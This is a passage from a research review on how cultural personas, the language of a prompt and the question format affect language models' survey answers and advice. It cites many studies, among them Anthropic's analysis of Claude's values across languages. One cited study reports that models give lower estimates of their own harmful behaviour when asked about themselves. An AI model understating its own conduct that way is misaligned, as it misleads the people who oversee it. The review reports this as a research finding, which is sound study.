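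This is weaker evidence against a simple readout than it seems, because the two methods still disagreed on 32% to 44% of questions when no group was named. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from choosing an option rather than stating percentages. The chosen answers were also not clearly worse. On a score that gives 1 for matching the group's most common answer, Llama scored 0.813 with its choices and 0.791 with its stated percentages, and Qwen scored 0.799 and 0.809. The stated percentages were better mainly at showing how divided people are. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier called this difference the "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

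*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) separates what a model says it would do from what it says is socially accepted. Its scenarios set a local custom against a personal preference. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India can wait for the host or start while the food is hot. Five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini answered both kinds of question. Without a persona, they chose the personal preference in 32.6% of answers about what they would do and 15.3% of answers about what is socially accepted. With a persona, the figures were 34.4% and 16.1%.

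The effect was larger than average in GPT-5.4-mini. The persona raised its preference for going its own way from 13.6% to 26.4% but barely changed its view of what is appropriate (9.7% to 10.1%). Across the models, the persona's country affected preferences but had no measurable effect on views of what is appropriate. This means that a model answering as a persona does more than repeat local custom. It could still be making a forecast, since predicting what an individual will do differs from predicting what people approve of.

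Borah and colleagues also put the two questions to 200 people in five countries, and the answers followed no common pattern. Brazilians chose the preference for themselves more often than they thought others would accept it (42.1% against 30.0%), while South Africans did so less often (33.9% against 41.1%). Adding a persona moved OLMo and Qwen closer to the human rates and DeepSeek further from them.

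For three of Wedgwood's four models, persona answers can fairly be called a weaker match to survey data than forecasts. It is plausible but unproven that persona answers are themselves forecasts. A questionnaire could not rule out that a model had adopted a value, because a model that had done so might give the same answers.

### Does training hold back the first person?

A rival explanation is that post-training, which teaches chatbots to be careful with contested opinions, makes a model hold back when it speaks as a persona. A model playing someone who thinks that men make better business executives might soften the answer because it has to state the opinion in the first person, whereas in a forecast it can attribute the opinion to somebody else. The chatbot in the 2023 experiments was this cautious by default. Asked about sex between unmarried adults, it answered that it depends on the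 situation and added that, as an AI system, it has no personal beliefs on such issues.

First-person wording affects how models describe themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would behave in various ways, including harmful ones, and how often capable AI agents in general would. The models gave lower estimates for the harmful behaviours when asked about themselves. They were answering as themselves, so the same bias might not appear when they answer as a persona.

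*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of post-training's role. It compares three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from an American survey. Each model answered repeatedly as a participant and also estimated the percentages directly. The larger Olmo base model did about equally well at both, with average errors of 0.443 as a participant and 0.460 as an estimator. After post-training, its error rose to 0.643 as a participant and fell to 0.347 as an estimator. Qwen showed the same reversal. The smaller Olmo did not, but it too became much worse at answering as a participant.

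Post-training thus seems to cause much of the gap between speaking as a person and predicting that person's answer. Restraint is a doubtful explanation, though, because restrained personas should sound too much alike. The post-trained personas instead made the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as large as they really are, while the base models showed only around 70% of the real differences. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the Assistant character described by Marks and colleagues may be imitating the persona, which would narrow the range of answers. They also offer a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes outputs less varied.

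Changing the grammatical person has little effect on its own. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models. In the best of them, "You are a Hispanic woman" and "Think of a Hispanic woman" gave the same average distance from real opinions, 0.14, while presenting the same facts as an interview reduced it to 0.12. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) tested how well three recent models predicted the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. Moving from second to third person brought no detectable gain in agreement with individuals, and where it changed the errors or the overall distribution, it made them worse. If the word "you" triggered the restraint, these changes should have helped. However, neither experiment named countries, and Wedgwood's forecasting prompt may help because of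 its explicit request for a prediction.

An experiment to separate the two explanations would use matched base and post-trained models and put every question in the same format, without the phrase about the model's own view. The researchers would first sort the questions by whether post-training discourages the country's usual answer. If restraint is the cause, the persona should be less accurate than the forecast mainly on the discouraged answers, such as that men make better executives, and only after post-training. If the persona is just a weaker forecast, it should also be less accurate on harmless questions, such as whether children should learn thrift, and the base model should already show the gap. The experiment could also have a narrator report which option an invented Egyptian chose. That would keep the individual character but remove the first person, so accuracy should improve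 if restraint is the cause.

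## Changing the language of a conversation compared with naming a culture

Most people who use a chatbot in Arabic or Japanese never tell it to answer as an Egyptian or a Japanese person. But the language they write in is also a clue to their culture, and it could be a better one than a country's name. A model's Japanese comes largely from text that Japanese people wrote for each other, while much of what it has learned about "a Japanese person" may come from foreigners' descriptions.

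An early test had mixed results. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) asked four models World Values Survey questions in Arabic and English, prompting them to answer as Egyptians and Americans of various ages, classes and levels of education. All four models matched American survey respondents better than Egyptian ones. Using a country's main language improved the match for GPT-3.5 and for AceGPT-Chat, a model adapted to Arabic. But a third model, mT0-XXL, matched Americans better in Arabic than in English, according to *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025). Every prompt described a persona, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of language.

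### Eleven countries in eleven languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, separated the two cues. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 24 questions of Hofstede's module and 39 from the World Values Survey. They chose 11 countries and paired each with one language, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each question came in four versions:

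- in the local language, with nothing added
- in the local language, with a request to reply "from the perspective of a human"
- in the local language, with a request to reply as, for example, a Turkish person
- in English, with the same request to reply as a Turkish person

Twelve runs of each produced 332,640 responses. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté left the first version out of their main analyses because the models alternated between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes called leisure very important and sometimes not important at all, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any.

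They measured agreement with people by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For each question, they correlated a model's average answers for the 11 countries with the people's averages. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together from country to country, even if the model makes the differences far too small. For each country, they also correlated the model's answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with the people's answers, which shows how well the model reproduces that country's overall profile. The table gives averages over all ten models.

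| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions, across countries | World Values Survey, across countries | Profile of the intended country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no culture named | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Naming the culture helped much more than changing the language. On power distance, the correlation was −0.04 when only the language changed and 0.62 when an English prompt named the culture. On individualism, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.78. Prompts aimed at other countries also match a country's profile to some extent, so they serve as the baseline for the profile correlations. Compared with that baseline, using the country's language raised the correlation by 0.08 and naming its culture raised it by 0.16.

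Changing the language affected the answers. Relative to their average, answers to the World Values Survey questions varied about as much between languages (0.16) as between cultures named in English (0.18), and answers to Hofstede's questions varied more (0.21 against 0.15). But the variation between languages had little to do with how people differ between the corresponding countries. Uneven translation is a poor explanation for this mismatch. The survey's official German version asks about something narrower than "having casual sex", but people in Germany answered that version too, so the difference in wording should have brought the model's answers closer to theirs.

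Naming the culture in its local language worked no better than naming it in English. It was clearly worse on Hofstede's dimensions, and its lead of 0.02 on country profiles is negligible. This can happen even if the persona is no weaker in the local language, because changing the language has largely unrelated effects that add noise to the comparison between countries. When all the prompts are in English, only the country's name changes, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the name.

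Under almost every prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. Japanese people's answers to these questions resemble those of people in the other three countries. The responses to an English prompt for an Indian person's answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and at 0.72 with Americans'.

The Arab persona was the exception. Its answers in English correlated more strongly with those of people in Iran (0.67) and Turkey (0.62) than with those of Americans (0.47) or Germans (0.39). The correlation with Egyptians was only 0.48, although the Egyptian survey results were the target. The models may have produced a general picture of the Middle East. The Egyptian figure is also based on fewer questions than the others, because the survey in Egypt left out four of the 23. All four were about sexual morality, on which countries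 differ widely.

Answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable show how the models' default values persist. The relative variation between countries was 0.59 among people, but only 0.10 among the models' answers in different languages. Naming the culture in English raised the models' variation to 0.29, about half the human figure. Some personas instead exaggerated the culture into a caricature. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

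These models date from 2024, but language still has a weak effect in newer ones. When Wedgwood and colleagues compared framings, using a country's language alone moved the answers of three of the four models slightly further from those of its people. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compared models with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and concluded that being skilled in a language does not necessarily give a model the values of its speakers.

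Models also don't always use what they can infer about a user. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes conversations that range from giving no hint of the user's background to stating it outright. The questions involve things like temperature and price, where the right unit or currency depends on the country. Models could work out the background but failed to apply it in their answers. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) call the difference made by explicitly mentioning the cultural context the "explicit-implicit localization gap".

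### Expressed values in conversations with Claude

Surveys measure stated values, whereas *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, provides evidence about enacted values from ordinary use. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice on a job offer. The sample drew equally on three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

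The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's replies and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then used a statistical technique to combine values that tended to appear together into four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor against execution, which here means a polished and confident result. A conversation with much encouragement and little fact-checking would fall towards the warm end of the second axis.

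Claude's replies differed most between languages on two scales, one running from warmth to rigor and the other from candor to execution. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite phrases, humor and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. They were most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

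Models differed most on the other two axes, caution against deference and depth against brevity. On the first, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations more cautious than the average conversation and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 more deferential, a gap of 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. On depth against brevity, the gap was 0.37. Differences of this size are hard to notice in a single reply but add up over millions of conversations.

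People who write in Hindi may ask Claude for different things than people who write in Russian, and that alone could make Claude's replies differ. The researchers therefore controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. These controls rule out the simplest explanation, that users of one language ask for more homework help and users of another ask for more emotional support. They don't rule out subtler differences within a topic, such as the user's age, profession or tone, which Anthropic names as possible influences. Giving Claude the same requests in each language would remove this problem.

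The measurement has weaknesses too. Claude did the labelling, and it may mistake a courtesy that Hindi requires and English does not for warmth. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

Even if the language differences are real, they do not show that Claude adopts the values of a language's speakers. Anthropic did not compare the replies with what people in India or Russia value, and brevity and candor are closer to manners than to the views on religion and family that surveys measure. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences, but suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages' data may contain more professional writing than others'.

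### The same dilemma by two routes

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, August 2026) reports the missing experiment, which compares changing the language with assigning a persona on identical requests. Won and Hu put 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum to eight models. In one condition, the model read the question and answered it in one of 12 other languages, then translated its answer into English. In the other, it received the English question with the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker", or the equivalent for another language, and answered in English.

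One user complained about a boyfriend who answers any criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5, writing in Korean, suggested a gentle reply that included "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him that they wouldn't solve anything if he kept making it about his intentions.

Won and Hu also tested whether such differences affected the recommended action. The models chose between confronting the problem directly, withdrawing, and redirecting, which meant a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise. With the original English questions and no persona, the models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time. The native-speaker persona lowered this to 32.3% and the native-language condition to 28.8%, so the persona produced about a third of the change that the language did.

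Mistranslated questions do not explain the effect. When Won and Hu translated the foreign-language questions back into English before asking them, the share was 35.4%, slightly above the original. When they kept the questions in the foreign language but asked for answers in English, the share was 30.1%. Most of the shift therefore came from the language of the question rather than that of the answer.

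Confrontation rates were lowest for East Asian languages, followed by Middle Eastern, Romance and Germanic ones, both when the language of the conversation changed and when the prompt assigned a persona. In each group, the rates were three to five points higher with the persona. The persona seems to evoke some of the same associations as the language, but more weakly.

The gap between the two routes averaged 3.5 points, but it was much larger in the commercial models than in the open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 30.4% of the time with the persona and 19.3% in the native languages, and the gaps for GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o were 7.4 and 5.4 points. Across the five open models, the average gap was less than one point. The finding therefore applies mainly to the commercial models, which are also the ones most people consult.

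In open-ended advice, models given the persona used more friendly and supportive words but gave less help with planning what to do. The result on planning does not hold for every model. GPT-4o lost far more practical guidance with the persona than in the native languages, while GPT-5.5 lost about the same amount either way and Claude Opus 4.6 lost slightly less with the persona.

"Native Korean speaker" is also a weak cultural instruction. It doesn't specify where the person lives or what they value, and a model could reasonably treat it as a remark about the speaker's English. Naming South Korea might have changed the advice more. Won and Hu did not ask Korean speakers what they would advise, so the results don't show which approach produces more Korean advice.

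### Names and wording that pass for culture

Text in another language can look more culturally specific than it is. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write stories and news items about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. Software picked out cultural markers such as Paris, Grandma Li, croissants and the abacus, and another model rated each marker's relevance to each of the three cultures from 1 to 7. Markers scored between 2.4 and 4.8 points higher for the culture of the text's language than for the other two, which looks like strong cultural grounding.

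Feng and colleagues then checked how much of this came from surface features of the text. They trained a simple classifier to guess the original language from a marker alone. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original text and 72.1% after translation into English. When they also replaced names with a neutral token, accuracy fell to 55.8%. Guessing would give 33.3%, so the two changes together removed about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

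Something other than names and wording clearly remained, but it may not be values, since a detail such as a croissant is still a clue after translation. The test is also somewhat unfair to the models, because masking the name "Beijing" in a story set there removes part of the story's content. The result does rule out treating such details as evidence of a cultural outlook, because a model can move a story from Boston to Beijing without changing its characters' priorities. The sample was also small, with only 6.6% of the stories and news items containing any marker.

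This problem affects some of the evidence on conversations more than the rest. Anthropic labeled replies in their original language, so set polite phrases could count as values. Won and Hu translated the advice into English first, which removes some of the original wording. Their forced-choice task is even less affected, because a single label such as "redirection" contains no names or style.

### Why the two routes disagree

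Naming a culture probably leads a model to use what it has learned about that culture's people, while writing in the culture's language leads it to follow patterns from text and training in that language. If both cues instead activated a single set of Korean values, for example, a Korean persona and a Korean conversation should change the model's answers in much the same way. The advice results fit this prediction only roughly. The survey results fit it badly, since naming a culture moved answers towards those of its people but using its language mostly did not.

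Other research on how models treat social groups supports this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes results from Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed responses in ways that only partly overlapped. The choice of cue could even reverse conclusions about bias.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating a language as a country. People speak Arabic in more than 20 countries, and a question in English could come from Texas or Mumbai. A model that treated every Arabic speaker as Egyptian would be making a mistake, so a poor match between its Arabic answers and Egyptian values is not always a failure.

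The disagreement between these results does not mean that either cue has only a shallow effect. Changing the language of a conversation changed which action the models recommended, even though nobody had asked for different values, so it affected enacted values more than the native-speaker persona did. Yet language was the weaker cue for matching survey answers. The two comparisons used different models and personas, but together they suggest that the cue that best matches survey answers may not be the one that most affects advice.

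The results are evidence that a persona instruction does not fix a set of values by itself. Translation changes the wording of a prompt but keeps its meaning, so a deep change in values should survive it. For the same personas, however, the correlation on Hofstede's dimensions was 0.53 in English and 0.28 in the local languages. An operator who writes and tests a cultural prompt in English could therefore get different values once customers start writing in Turkish. The model's default values also vary across languages, so some of this instability comes from the model rather than the persona.

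## Whether a model's survey answers are stable enough to count as values

Unsurprisingly, a persona's answers shift between languages, since translating a questionnaire changes many things at once. Researchers have also tested changes that should make no difference, such as listing "very important" last instead of first. If these changes shift a model's answers as much as naming a country in the prompt does, it is hard to argue that naming the country changed the model's values.

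Khan and colleagues made the best-known case that survey answers are this fragile. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large each question three times, with randomness set to zero. They tested separately whether a model's alignment with a culture is stable, whether alignment on a few issues extends to others, and whether a prompt can steer it.

### Testing the three assumptions

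One test of stability used 180 four-option questions from the Pew and World Values Survey collection, with human answers from 15 countries. It reversed the order of the options, or asked models for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these format changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of differences between countries.

A second experiment tested values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models' preferences depended on the number of points on the rating scale, on whether they compared two letters or rated each alone, and on whether they had to give reasons. They also depended on whether the prompt described a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and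 colleagues call the change of role trivial, but an applicant and a manager may well want different things from a letter. The study also had no human baseline for the format changes, although people's answers change with the format too.

Khan and colleagues tested extrapolation using Hofstede's questionnaire and 65 countries. They grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. But groups based on human scores failed in the same way, so the problem lies more with Hofstede's dimensions than with language models. Each model also answered for only a fifth of the countries, so the results mix differences between countries with differences between models.

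To steer the models, the prompt told them to imagine being a person from a particular country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. The average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between the people of different countries. A prompt that software had optimized on half of the questions lowered the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries represent a population better than a model told to answer as one of its members.

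That comparison is stricter than it looks, because a country's figure is presumably an average, while a model without randomness picks one option. Suppose that 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of a country's people choose the four options, scored 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The average is 0.5, and a randomly chosen inhabitant's answer differs from it by 0.3 on average, more than twice the typical difference between countries. Such an inhabitant would therefore fail this test about as badly as the models did with the optimized prompt.

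The ratio of 6.14 is too large for this explanation. It would put the models' answers roughly 0.7 away from people's on a typical question, which is further than random answers would usually be. Either the prompt produced very extreme answers or something went wrong in matching the options to the scale.

### How a neutral option changed a conclusion

A 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, placing American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Their prompts forced a choice between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving someone from another, for every pair among 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no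 preference" every time.

GPT-4o looks biased in the first result and impartial in the second. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the forced choice. That may go too far, because a model with no leaning should produce no ranking even when forced to choose. They asked about each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option should have cancelled out. GPT-4o could have a weak leaning that appears only when it can't answer that people are equal. If so, the two formats measure different things, and neither alone shows how the model would treat people.

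### Decoding, reasoning and the structure of answers

Two technical choices also matter. A researcher can ask for a bare number or have the model reason step by step first. The software can always take the most probable next token (greedy decoding) or sample, so that repeated runs differ. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared all four combinations on four small models, using 143 World Values Survey questions and no persona.

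The table gives the mean squared difference from Americans' average answers, with answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, this difference is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
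| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Depending on the settings, Mistral was either about as close to Americans as some Western populations are to each other or nearly three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians. Sampling always reduced the distance, partly because the average of many sampled answers can fall between two options, as a national average does, while a single greedy answer can't. Libovický found that a stable estimate takes about 100 samples, but most earlier studies had used between one and ten. When the models sampled their answers, step-by-step reasoning reduced the distance for three of them but doubled it for EuroLLM.

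A good average can also hide a different failure. People's opinions come in bundles: those who want religion to play a larger part in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's self-correlation distance measures whether a model's answers are bundled in the same way. For each pair of questions, it takes the correlation between the answers across people, and the same correlation across a model's separate conversations, counting each conversation as one respondent. It then combines the differences over all pairs:

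distance = √ Σ (r_model − r_people)²

An invented example with 20 respondents and two yes-or-no questions, one on religion and one on mothers, shows what averages miss.

| Answers (religion, mothers) | People | Rigid model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Yes, no | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| No, yes | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| No, no | 7 | 10 | 5 |

In every column, half of the respondents say yes to each question, so both models match the human averages exactly. But the correlation between the two answers is 0.4 among people, 1 in the rigid model, where the answers always agree, and 0 in the scattered model, where they are unrelated. Each pair of questions counts twice, once in each order, so the rigid model's distance is √(2 × 0.6²) = 0.85 and the scattered model's is √(2 × 0.4²) = 0.57.

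The real models were mostly too rigid. National populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while every model was more than 1.1 from Americans. With step-by-step reasoning, Mistral had the best averages of all, but its self-correlation distance was 1.62. Across models and settings, closer averages tended to go with a worse correlation structure. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) similarly warns that comparing only the distribution of answers to each question can miss differences in how the answers correlate.

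Some of the rigidity may come from the procedure. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so it could read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. The runs also differed only by chance, whereas human respondents differ in upbringing, age and faith. A fairer test would give a model many different personas from one country and check whether their answers correlate with each other in the same way as those of real people from that country. Personas also raise the narrower question of whether items that measure the same value agree with each other.

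### Does multiple choice hide better answers?

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, blame the closed format. They told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They tested the original options, a reversed version and two open formats. The open formats gave the model a proposition, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and asked it either to take a clear stance or to respond freely. GPT-4o then converted the open answers into survey options, and its choices matched the researchers' in about 96% of the 200 cases they checked.

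Reversing the answer scale could change the values a persona appeared to hold. On a scale where 10 meant "very important", GPT-4o's German persona rated the importance of God at 6. When 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, which is equivalent to 3 on the original scale.

The table shows scores averaged across the five models on the ten questions used to make the cultural map, asked in English. An exact match scores 100, and a close answer gets partial credit.

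| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 69.2 | 72.8 | 58.6 | 66.8 |
| Reversed options | 70.9 | 72.9 | 55.1 | 66.3 |
| Open, clear stance | 60.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Open, free expression | 72.4 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 70.3 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely. The averages rise by two to three points overall, mostly because of the American persona. Demanding a clear stance worsened the match for the German persona. Reversing the answer options barely changed the averages but greatly changed the scores of individual models. GPT-4's score with the American persona fell from 73.9 to 49.4, though with only ten questions, a few changed answers can cause a drop that large.

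Open formats did better on Hofstede's questions, producing all three of the statistically significant matches with a country's profile. But those propositions named the nationality, as in "For the Germans, having pleasant people to work with is of utmost importance". This wording is about what Germans think, much like a forecasting prompt, and forecasts had matched survey data better than personas in most of the models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested. Open formats may therefore have done better because the question changed, not because the models could answer freely.

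However, the later *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that cultural role-play brought commercial models' answers to Hofstede's questionnaire closer to people's, but did not consistently improve the models' open-ended answers.

### The case that models are consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about stability. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. Their 8,000 questions, most of them written by GPT-4, cover more than 300 topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The models included GPT-4o and several open models with at least 34 billion weights.

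The measure of inconsistency is 0 when the answers never change and about 0.46 when they swing completely between support and opposition. Across related questions on American topics, the post-trained Llama 3 averaged 0.19, while 84 human participants averaged 0.29. The large models were also at least as consistent as people across paraphrases. They were fairly consistent across translations, and somewhat less consistent in open-ended writing than in multiple choice.

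Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, though for GPT-4o the gap was only about 17%. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. Base models were more consistent than their post-trained versions and varied less from topic to topic. The human participants, like the post-trained models, were more consistent on some topics than on others.

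The comparison with people favours the models because Moore and colleagues recorded a model's probabilities but only a person's final answer. A person who wavers and changes sides counts as having reversed completely, while a model that moves from 55% support to 45% counts as having hardly changed. A model that always gave both sides 50% would score as perfectly consistent without favouring either. This might explain some of the base models' good results.

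Moore and colleagues also tried to steer the models by adding the name of one of Schwartz's values, such as "universalism", to a question. Unrelated value words often moved the answers more than the relevant one did. A single word is a much weaker instruction than a persona, but the result fits Khan and colleagues' doubts about steering. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for having a value but don't claim that it is enough, and they say that a model could be consistent about the wrong values.

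The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Moore and colleagues mostly reworded questions, while Khan and colleagues mostly rearranged answers. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) did both with four families of open models in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. They measured consistency as the share of a question's variants that received its most common answer. On political and value questions, consistency was 0.888 for paraphrases and 0.933 for replacing a few words with near-synonyms, but only 0.328 for reordering the options.

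Reordering the answers also lowered the score on factual questions, to 0.485. A model that can answer a factual question correctly should do so wherever the answer appears in the list, so much of this instability has nothing to do with values. The score is low enough that the way reordered answers were scored may also have contributed. Even so, the drop was larger on value questions, where a model has no correct answer to keep its responses consistent.

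### Newer models

Tests that include newer models give mixed results. For *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French. The test uses 62 statements to measure economic and social views. When the models answered in Spanish or French instead of English, the ranking reversed in four or five of the ten pairs of models, though some of those pairs were nearly tied. When they reworded the statements or used another questionnaire, differences between the languages remained, but particular shifts changed in size and sometimes in direction.

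In a test of judgment about actions, models differed widely in how much the question format changed their answers. *DelegationBench* (2026) asked ten models whether an AI agent should act or check with its user first, putting the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats. How often a model chose to act varied between formats by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Models that repeated their answers more reliably also changed less between formats.

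Nguyen and Ahmad, who placed twelve models on the cultural map, offer a way to decide when an answer is too noisy to use. For each model and question, they compute

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models. That happened in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions but only one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Where models agree, even slight noise can produce a high ratio, because it is divided by small differences. The ratio can also hide instability. Claude changed its rating of how justifiable homosexuality is in 25 of 29 rewordings, yet the typical ratio for that question was low. Claude's ratings had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on the ten-point scale, so it was adjusting its degree of approval more than reversing its view.

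Steady answers do not have to be values, either. When Huang and Lee gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same respondent's profile ten times, its agreement with itself was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's was as low as 0.60. Claude's score could come from an adopted outlook or from a fixed stereotype about people with that profile. Stereotyping is plausible because Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, greatly overstated how well people's backgrounds predict their attitudes, and that larger models did this too.

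### Shallow values, no values or a poor instrument

These explanations predict different patterns of instability. If the questionnaire is a poor instrument for models, the instability should come mainly from how it presents the options, affect factual questions too, and shrink as models get better at multiple choice. The evidence fits the first two predictions fairly well but the third only loosely, since recent models still differ widely in how stable their answers are. If the questionnaire is at fault, averaging answers over many option orders and wordings should also remove much of the error. *DelegationBench* found that varying the order of the options brought every model's choices closer to human judgments.

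Large models give fairly consistent answers when survey questions are paraphrased, and their answers are more stable on some topics than on others. Neither pattern would be expected if models had no values, even in the thin sense of steady tendencies. The strongest sceptical view, that survey answers reveal nothing about a model, is therefore hard to defend for current large models, though it remains plausible for small ones.

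If a model's values were shallow, its answers would hold when a question was reworded but change easily when the model was asked for reasons, given a new role or questioned in another language. Some evidence fits this pattern too, especially on contested subjects such as euthanasia. But people also waver on euthanasia, and we don't conclude that they have no values. A model's uncertainty on such a subject may just mean that its training favored more than one answer.

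For cultural prompting, the stability of a single answer matters less than the stability of the shift the prompt produces. If reversing the options lowers the model's default answer and its answer as an Egyptian by the same amount, the shift is unchanged. Most of these experiments tested either default answers or persona answers, so they cannot show how much of a cultural shift comes from the question format. Measuring that would require asking every question with and without the country's name, in each order and wording, and comparing the shifts. A shift that persisted across these formats would be a real effect of the prompt, although it could still appear only in questionnaires.

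## Personas in questionnaires and in replies to everyday requests

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, since revised), Song, Choi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a persona's effect carries over from questionnaires to ordinary replies. They used open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Telling a model that it was old or right-wing changed its questionnaire answers in roughly the way that real groups of people differ. Its replies to everyday requests also changed, but the changes did not resemble those differences.

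### Two measurements of the same ten values

For the first measurement, the models used a six-point scale to rate the descriptions in the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Song and colleagues presented each item with the options in both orders and averaged the answers, which gave every model a score for each of Schwartz's ten values.

The second uses a dataset from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), built from 104 real requests. People had sent some of these to chatbots, and the rest come from the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each request.

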